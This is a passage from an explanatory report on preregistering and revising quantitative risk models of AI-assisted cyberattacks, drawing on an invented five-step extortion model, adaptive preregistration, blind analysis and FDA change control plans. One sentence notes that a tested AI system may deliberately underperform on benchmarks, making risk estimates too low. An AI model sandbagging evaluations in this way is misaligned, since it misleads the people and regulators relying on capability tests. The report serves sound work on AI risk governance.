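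Murray and colleagues treat alternative routes as independent. In the invented model, adding a second, independent way into a machine raises the expected damage from $78 million to $109 million. But the two ways may not be independent, because a well-run company may defend against both and a careless one against neither. If they always succeed or fail together, the expected damage stays at $78 million. Assuming that alternative routes are independent therefore tends to make the total too high, whereas assuming that successive steps are independent tends to make it too low.

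The models also make no allowance for unlisted attack routes. Modellers can account for these with a "leak" term, a small probability that the attack succeeds in some other way. A leak of 2% per attempt would raise the invented total from $78 million to $96 million. SaferAI's team set the leak to zero for simplicity, but acknowledged that some routes were probably missing. A nonzero leak would have been hard to estimate and easy to use for tuning the model, but setting it to zero is also an estimate, which is almost certainly too low.

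Murray and colleagues also warn that their method probably underestimates total risk when a few attacks cause most of the damage, because experts estimated averages rather than the full range of possible attacks. They want modellers to model these extreme cases separately.

All nine models also assume that benchmark scores are accurate. But testers may fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, or the system may deliberately underperform. The estimates from every model that uses the score would then be too low.

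### What rules and company frameworks fix in advance

Before AI companies test a system, their safety frameworks typically already state which safeguards they will apply if it reaches a certain capability. Murray and colleagues point out that these thresholds are based on capability rather than risk. A framework might specify what to do once an AI system can help a novice break into a network, without estimating how many novices would try or how much damage they would do.

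A company that uses capability thresholds instead of a risk model has no model to tune, which is an advantage. But someone still has to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to need safeguards, and that decision depends on an unstated view of how those capabilities lead to harm. The company can also still choose which tests count as evidence of a capability.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring companies that sign it to set out how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, using measurable tiers that they usually define by capability. But it fixes these thresholds much more firmly than the structure of the risk models. Because the Code doesn't define risk modelling methods, a company can meet its tiers while choosing the scenarios, the steps and the treatment of dependence after seeing some estimates. Companies that assess their own systems could exploit that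 freedom, since they have an incentive to report low risk, much as banks did.

A risk threshold would not be enough by itself, because someone has to connect the limit to the models. Murray and colleagues suggest working out how the modelled scenarios relate to the wider group they represent, and scaling the limit to match. Suppose a regulator allows $100 million of expected damage a year from all AI-assisted cybercrime. If the modelled scenarios account for half of that damage, their limit is $50 million; if they account for a quarter, $25 million. Nobody has good data on this share, so a company that could choose it after estimating the risk could set it high enough to meet a fixed overall limit without changing the model.

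SaferAI hopes to preregister predictions for uplift studies, experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without AI. This would test some of its parameters against results the team could not have known. A study would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 0.6 to 0.7 at one step. The plan covers predictions made with the model but not its structure. Carlsmith and SaferAI both published their structures together with their estimates, so neither model was fully preregistered.

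## Procedures for revising a registered risk model as evidence arrives

A registered risk model goes out of date as attackers change their methods, companies improve their defences, and developers release AI systems that can do steps people used to do themselves. The team needs to be able to revise the model to keep its estimates current, but registration hardly constrains a team that can make any change it likes.

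Jackson and colleagues, whose 2026 paper came out of a workshop with 22 experts, want modellers to choose a structure carefully at the start because it is difficult to revisit later. But they also point out that most current risk models are snapshots of one likely attack against one assumed defence, while real attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. A modeller could build that adaptation into the model, which would take many more parameters, or keep the model simple and update it often. Workshop participants worried that the field has too few resources to keep up.

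### When to reopen a model

The participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model. They generally agreed that updates should respond to changes in the evidence and not only follow a calendar. Jackson and colleagues list four plausible triggers:

- A developer releases a significantly more capable AI system.
- Somebody documents a new kind of attack campaign.
- A new evaluation of AI capabilities produces results.
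- A core assumption of the risk model turns out to be false.

Triggers for revising the model, such as the release of a "significantly more capable" AI system or a new attack campaign, need more detail before a team could register them. A team that dislikes the likely effect on its risk estimate could decide that a new system isn't "significantly more capable". A required score on a named test would leave less room for argument. New AI systems and attack campaigns will also usually raise the estimate, so a team that responded only to those would miss evidence that the risk had fallen, such as most companies adopting a defence that blocks a step in the attack. A fixed annual review is a useful addition because its date isn't chosen for its effect on the estimate.

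A team needs a written record of its assumptions to notice when one fails. Jackson and colleagues suggest listing the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence for each and the team's confidence in it. The team would then monitor incident databases, threat reports and logs of how attackers use AI systems. For the invented cyber-attack model, the team would record its assumption that success at one step does not change the probability of success at the next. It would also note that it has no direct evidence for this assumption and that tests of AI agents on whole attacks could overturn it. AI companies hold many of the usage logs, so an outside team would need their cooperation.

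Jackson and colleagues warn that data on attacks made without AI will become scarce as attackers use AI in ways that outsiders can't see. A team that wants to estimate how much AI adds to the risk should therefore freeze its no-AI baseline early. If it revises the baseline years later, it may be impossible to check the new figure.

### Adaptive preregistration

Ordinary preregistration assumes that researchers can make every decision before they analyse the data. *A primer on Adaptive Preregistration* (2024) explains why modellers often can't. They may have to see how a variable is distributed before they choose a formula for it, or their software may fail to fit the model they planned. In *But I can't preregister my research*, Gould and colleagues propose adaptive preregistration, a method for registering models that will change, and test it on one project. The peer-reviewed version appeared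 in *Methods in Ecology and Evolution* in April 2026.

One half of the method is registered flexibility, which means recording in advance which finding will lead to which change. Gould and colleagues require the modeller to state three things:

1. What the modeller needs to know before going on, and why.
2. Which analysis will provide the answer, and which part of the data it will use.
3. How the modeller will interpret the result, including every option under consideration and the finding that would trigger each one.

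The team behind the invented model could use this to decide whether to treat the attack's five steps as independent. If an AI agent that succeeds at one step usually succeeds at the rest, the team should use one probability instead of multiplying five. An outside laboratory could run the agent through the whole attack 20 times on a test network. The team would register that it will treat the attack as a single step if the agent completes nine or more runs, and keep five independent steps otherwise.

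Suppose the agent succeeds at each step 70% of the time. If the steps are independent, it should complete three or four of the 20 attacks, and if they always succeed or fail together, it should complete about 14. In either case, the test would lead to the wrong choice less than 1% of the time.

The rule works badly if the truth lies in between. Suppose the agent succeeds at each step with probability 0.9 in half the runs and 0.5 in the other half. The average is still 0.7, but the agent completes 31% of the attacks, which implies expected damage of $311 million a year. The rule would keep the five independent steps 86% of the time, in which case the team would report $168 million. A third option for middling results would help, but the team has to think of it before the test.

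The other half of the method is interim preregistration, in which the modeller registers as much as possible, does that part of the work, and then registers a new version before starting the next part. Each version guards only against adjusting the model to fit evidence that arrives after it is registered, so the team has to register its rule about dependence before the 20 runs.

Version numbers help readers track changes to the registration. A draft starts at 0.1.0, and the first complete registration is 1.0.0. Any change to the plan raises the first number, so the next plan is 2.0.0, while added detail raises only the second. According to *A primer on Adaptive Preregistration*, the record should also explain how and why versions differ and link each change to the result that triggered it. Without that link, readers could see that the team merged five steps into one but not whether the 20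 runs were the reason.

### The river-vegetation trial

Gould and colleagues tested the method on a study in the Australian state of Victoria, where managers release water into rivers to keep riverbank plants healthy. The modellers wanted to know how well this works. They had patchy data and did not know in advance which models the data could support, so they registered their plans in three versions:

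| Version | What the modellers registered |
|---|---|
| 1 | The aims, the data, and the most complex model they hoped to use for each of two outcomes, the richness of the vegetation and how much ground it covered |
| 2 | A pilot analysis to find out which models were feasible |
| 3 | The main analysis, with a preferred model for each outcome, simpler alternatives, and rules for switching to them |

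The pilot used data from a single site with good records over time. This let the modellers explore without seeing how each model performed on the full dataset. But the main analysis included the pilot site, so the modellers used the same observations to choose the model and to support its results. A risk modelling team can avoid this by leaving its pilot panel's answers out of the final estimate.

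The modellers had three criteria for choosing a mathematical form for the plant data, but they could not say how much weight each should get. They registered only that they would be guided by how reliably the model captured the main associations, and an outsider can't check a decision against that. Risk modellers will face similar choices, such as how much weight to give a new theory of how attackers behave. If they can't write a rule for a choice, they can at least register who will make it and what that person will be allowed to see.

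Even the rules the modellers did write down were hard to find. Gould later compared the study with its registration and found the rules for choosing a mathematical form spread over four subsections. It took significant effort to work out why the modellers had used curves instead of straight lines in one part of the analysis. The modellers had also tried adding terms back into the simpler models without registering which combinations they would try or in what order. Gould and colleagues say they only partly achieved their aim of making the registration easy to check. The version numbers weren't much help either, because all three began with 0, which the method reserves for drafts.

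The project leader had expected registration to delay the analysis by about a month, but it took much longer. The modellers were new to preregistration, were helping to develop the registration form as they used it, and had to learn GitHub, a website for storing files and tracking their versions. The project lasted several years, and staff turnover and changing budgets complicated it further. The leader thought careful planning had saved some time in programming and writing up, but could not say how much.

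The leader also thought the modellers would probably have tried more structures and variables without registration. The lead modeller said this might have produced a better fit to the data but weaker links to the aims of the study. These accounts suggest that registration restricted tuning. However, both people helped develop the method and co-wrote the paper, and no second team analysed the same data without registering. The trial is better evidence about the practical difficulties, which its authors had no reason to exaggerate.

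### Registration in two phases

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* describes a simpler procedure with two registrations. Researchers complete the first form before they train a predictive model, recording the question, outcome, inputs, data and measure of success. They complete the second after they have chosen a model but before they test it, describing the model, saying whether they have already seen the test data, and listing any changes since the first form.

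An earlier study of social media shows why the first registration form should specify the outcome. Researchers can predict with almost 100% accuracy whether a post will be shared at least ten times, because very few posts are. When they predict the number of shares instead, the model explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first result as a success and leave out the second.

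A risk modelling team could use its first form to fix the scenario, the outcome, the summary statistic and the limit before contacting any experts. It would then try its questions on a pilot panel. Before questioning the main panel, it would complete the second form with the final steps, the treatment of dependence, the wording of the questions and a list of all changes. This would take less work than a long series of interim versions, but it would give the team only one planned opportunity to learn.

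In the small trial of this procedure, one participant registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the mean and kept to it even after deciding that the most common answer would be better. The second form would have allowed the change if the participant disclosed it. Two others thought they should be able to keep updating their registrations after a disappointing test, but the researchers told them that this would defeat the purpose. An interim preregistration has to come before the evidence that will test it, and people who hear that a registered model can change may overlook this condition.

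### Hiding the total during a revision

A team can also limit tuning through blind analysis, in which people can't see how their choices affect the result. In the trial just described, participants had to predict depression, and the researchers gave them the training data with the outcome columns shuffled. Participants could see how the answers to each question were distributed, but not which answers went with depression.

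For a new risk model, an outside custodian could keep one input, such as the damage per attack, multiplied by a secret factor until the modellers had frozen the structure. If the factor were between 0.1 and 10 and the displayed total were $400 million, the true total could be anywhere from $40 million to $4 billion. The modellers could still compare structures by the ratios of their totals.

Disguising an input with a secret factor doesn't work for a model the team has already published. The modellers know that the original version gave $78 million, so they could run it again with the disguised input and work out the factor. The custodian has to hide the new evidence instead, for example by withholding the experts' new probabilities until the modellers have settled the structure. Even then, the modellers know that treating five independent steps as one will raise the total, so blinding a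 revision is only partly effective and the team still needs to record its reasons.

Experts can also adjust their estimates to steer the total if they can work it out. To prevent this, a team could give each expert only some of the steps and not show anyone the total. But this conflicts with SaferAI's practice of asking the same people about every parameter, which helps preserve the links between one person's answers. A team that expects strong dependence between steps may reasonably prefer to show its experts the whole model and hide only the running total.

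Hiding the total also makes mistakes harder to notice. *Adaptive Preregistration for Modelling*, a registration form for ecologists by Gould, Fraser and colleagues, includes an informal "laugh test", in which people who did not build the model judge whether its results are believable. The feedback workshop in seismic studies has a similar purpose. With either check, a team could keep changing its model until the judges found the results believable, so it is safer to do the laugh test after freezing the model.

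### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same problem with medical devices that contain AI. A company generally needs to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is impractical for software the company wants to improve often. In December 2022, Congress gave a legal basis to predetermined change control plans, which let a company get approval for future changes when it first applies to sell the device.

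FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and its 2025 edition both divide a plan into three parts. The company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The testing section must include acceptance criteria, which the company sets in advance. For example, a company could plan to retrain its skin cancer software on new images and release the new version only if it detects at least as many cancers as the old one without more false alarms.

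Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that FDA recommends including only a limited number of specifically described changes in a plan. The law firm Ballard Spahr adds in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a company must make each change exactly as the plan prescribes. Any other significant change still requires a new application. This is stricter than adaptive preregistration, where a team can depart from its plan if it registers a new version and explains why.

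A company can often get FDA approval for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the company must compare its new device with the version that FDA originally reviewed. A regulator could similarly require developers to report how a risk model has changed from the first registered version as well as from the last one. Otherwise, five revisions that each lower the estimate by 10% would reduce $78 million to $46 million, and no single revision would look important.

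A company can test a device on patients whose diagnoses it knows. FDA says that these test data should be independent of the data used to build the software and should generally come from different hospitals or other sites. The main weakness of the comparison is that nobody can test an estimate of annual damage from AI-assisted attacks in this way before the year is over. The acceptance criteria for a revised risk model would therefore have to cover the process the team followed and the model's parts, such as how well it predicts an AI agent's performance on a test network. FDA's guidance is also a set of recommendations, so it isn't evidence of how well the plans have protected patients.

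### A worked revision

Suppose the team has registered the invented model with five independent steps, each with a probability of 0.6. A year later, tests show that one AI agent can carry out the entire attack. The experts raise the probability for each step to 0.7. They also conclude that the steps now succeed or fail together, because an agent that can get into a network is usually able to finish the job. The other parameters stay as they were. The expected annual damage under each combination is:

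| Probability of each step | Five independent steps | Steps succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $78 million | $600 million |
| 0.7 | $168 million | $700 million |

The estimate rises from $78 million to $700 million, a factor of nine. As with the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the split between structure and parameters depends on which the team changes first:

| Order | Effect of the new structure | Effect of the new probability |
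|---|---|---|
| Structure first | 7.7 | 1.17 |
| Probability first | 4.17 | 2.16 |

The effects multiply to nine in either order. The new probability matters more in the old structure, which raises it to the fifth power, so going from 0.6 to 0.7 multiplies the damage by 2.16. The new structure uses the probability only once, so the same change multiplies the damage by 1.17. Both calculations are correct, so someone who wants the revision to look like a routine update could change the probability first, and someone who wants to blame the new structure could change the structure first.

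One solution is to average over the two orders, so that nobody gets to choose between them. The geometric mean gives a factor of 5.7 for the structure and 1.6 for the probability. Economists call this kind of average a Shapley value. But it can't show which combination is closest to the truth, so the full table is more useful.

The team should publish the $168 million estimate from the frozen structure next to the $700 million estimate from the new one. Both exceed the $100 million limit, so a regulator could require safeguards without first deciding whether the structural change is justified. If the limit were $200 million, only the new estimate would exceed it, and readers would need both figures to see that the decision depends on the structural change.

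The evidence for full dependence is fairly weak in this example. An agent can be capable of all five steps and still fail at any of them by chance, as in the case above where the expected damage was $311 million. The test with 20 complete attacks would help if the team had registered how it would use the result. Jackson and colleagues also suggest comparing uplift study results with a risk model's estimates before adding the results to the model. The team should do the same with its test results and record how well the old version predicted them, since it can't run that check fairly once it has updated the parameters.

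The team may also have missed a more important revision. If a single agent can carry out an attack, a criminal could run many copies, and the 1,000 attempts a year could become 10,000. That would multiply both totals by ten, a bigger change than the one the team made. A registration should therefore require the team to review every parameter after a major trigger, including those the new evidence doesn't obviously concern.

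### How much delay a team can afford

The published estimate stays wrong until the revision is finished. If the true expected damage from attacks has risen to $700 million a year and the revision takes three months, the expected damage over those months is about $175 million, while the old estimate implies $19 million. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a revision that takes six months will describe AI systems that can complete tasks only about a third as long as the newest ones can.

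The river-vegetation trial suggests that a first registration could easily take several months, though it was a single, unusually difficult project and its leader expected the next to go faster. A team can't repeat that process for every new language model, since a suitable one may come out every couple of weeks. It needs triggers for revision that are strict enough that most releases don't meet them.

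Preparing alternatives in advance saves the most time. If the team has registered one version with five independent steps and another in which the steps succeed or fail together, it can calculate both the day it gets new probabilities, because neither version needs new questions.

Simpler models are also quicker to revise. Jackson and colleagues say that a system built around preregistered thresholds will probably need simpler and more repeatable models than exploratory research does. A simple model will miss some routes to harm, so a team might use it for decisions that have to be quick and a more detailed model for deciding which safeguards to improve.

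A team has to collect evidence, question experts and check calculations whether or not it registers the model. Registration mainly adds the work of writing rules at the start and getting approval for changes, which is worthwhile if the estimate will affect a decision in which somebody has a stake. For a rough internal estimate that the team will discard in a month, a dated note of the structure is probably enough.

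### A specimen registration

The following registration for the invented model combines parts of these procedures. The particular numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested the combination.

| Part of the model | What the team registers | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Expected damage in dollars from AI-assisted extortion of companies in one year | Nothing; a different outcome needs a separate model |
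| Steps | Five, with a definition of where each begins and ends | A new version, approved by outside reviewers |
| Dependence | Independent steps, with a fully dependent version reported alongside | The test with 20 complete attacks, with a rule for low, middling and high results |
| Step probabilities | The average from eight experts, with the exact questions | New answers to the same questions after a trigger |
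| Attackers, attempts and damage | Current values, their sources and the team's confidence in them | A review once a year and after every trigger |
| No-AI baseline | Values and the date of the evidence | Corrections of factual errors only |
| Summary statistic | The mean, with the median and an upper percentile | A new version, approved before anyone sees new estimates |
| Limit | $100 million a year, applied to the mean | The regulator, but not during a revision |
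| Earlier knowledge | Published estimates and limits that the team had already seen | Additions only |

The team should put all the rules for changing the model in one place, because scattered rules caused a lot of trouble in the river-vegetation trial. If no rule covers new evidence, the team can propose a new structure, but it has to label the change as a deviation and keep reporting the old version for at least a year.

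Some of a risk model's content may be too dangerous to publish. Workshop participants suggested sharing the structure of risk models more widely than their parameters, which can be more sensitive. A team could put the structure in a public registry, give the parameters to a trusted technical body, and publish a hash of the parameters so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody altered them.

Different people should authorise different changes. The modelling team can correct typing errors and add detail without approval, as long as it logs them. The custodian who holds the blinded numbers can confirm that a registered trigger has occurred. Outside reviewers must approve any change to the structure, and they see the reasons and the evidence but not the new total. Jackson and colleagues say that the same organisation should not provide services to an AI developer and later audit it, and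 they list random assignment of evaluators as a topic for research. Random assignment would keep a developer from choosing reviewers who are likely to agree with it.

An emergency rule is necessary because even a fast review may be too slow. The regulator could declare an emergency if a confirmed attack or an independent test shows that an AI system can do something the risk model treats as impossible or very unlikely, and waiting for a normal revision would leave people exposed to serious harm. The developer would then have to tighten its safeguards immediately, before a new estimate is ready.

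The emergency rule should allow changes to the safeguards but not to the model. If declaring an emergency let people replace the model's structure without review, anyone who wanted a different total would have a reason to declare one. The rule should also allow only stricter safeguards, because loosening them can wait for the normal procedure. Emergency restrictions will sometimes turn out to be unnecessary, so they should expire after, say, 60 days unless the reviewers approve a revised model that supports them. In the worked example, the regulator could restrict access to the agent on the day of the test, and the team could publish the $168 million and $700 million estimates a few weeks later.
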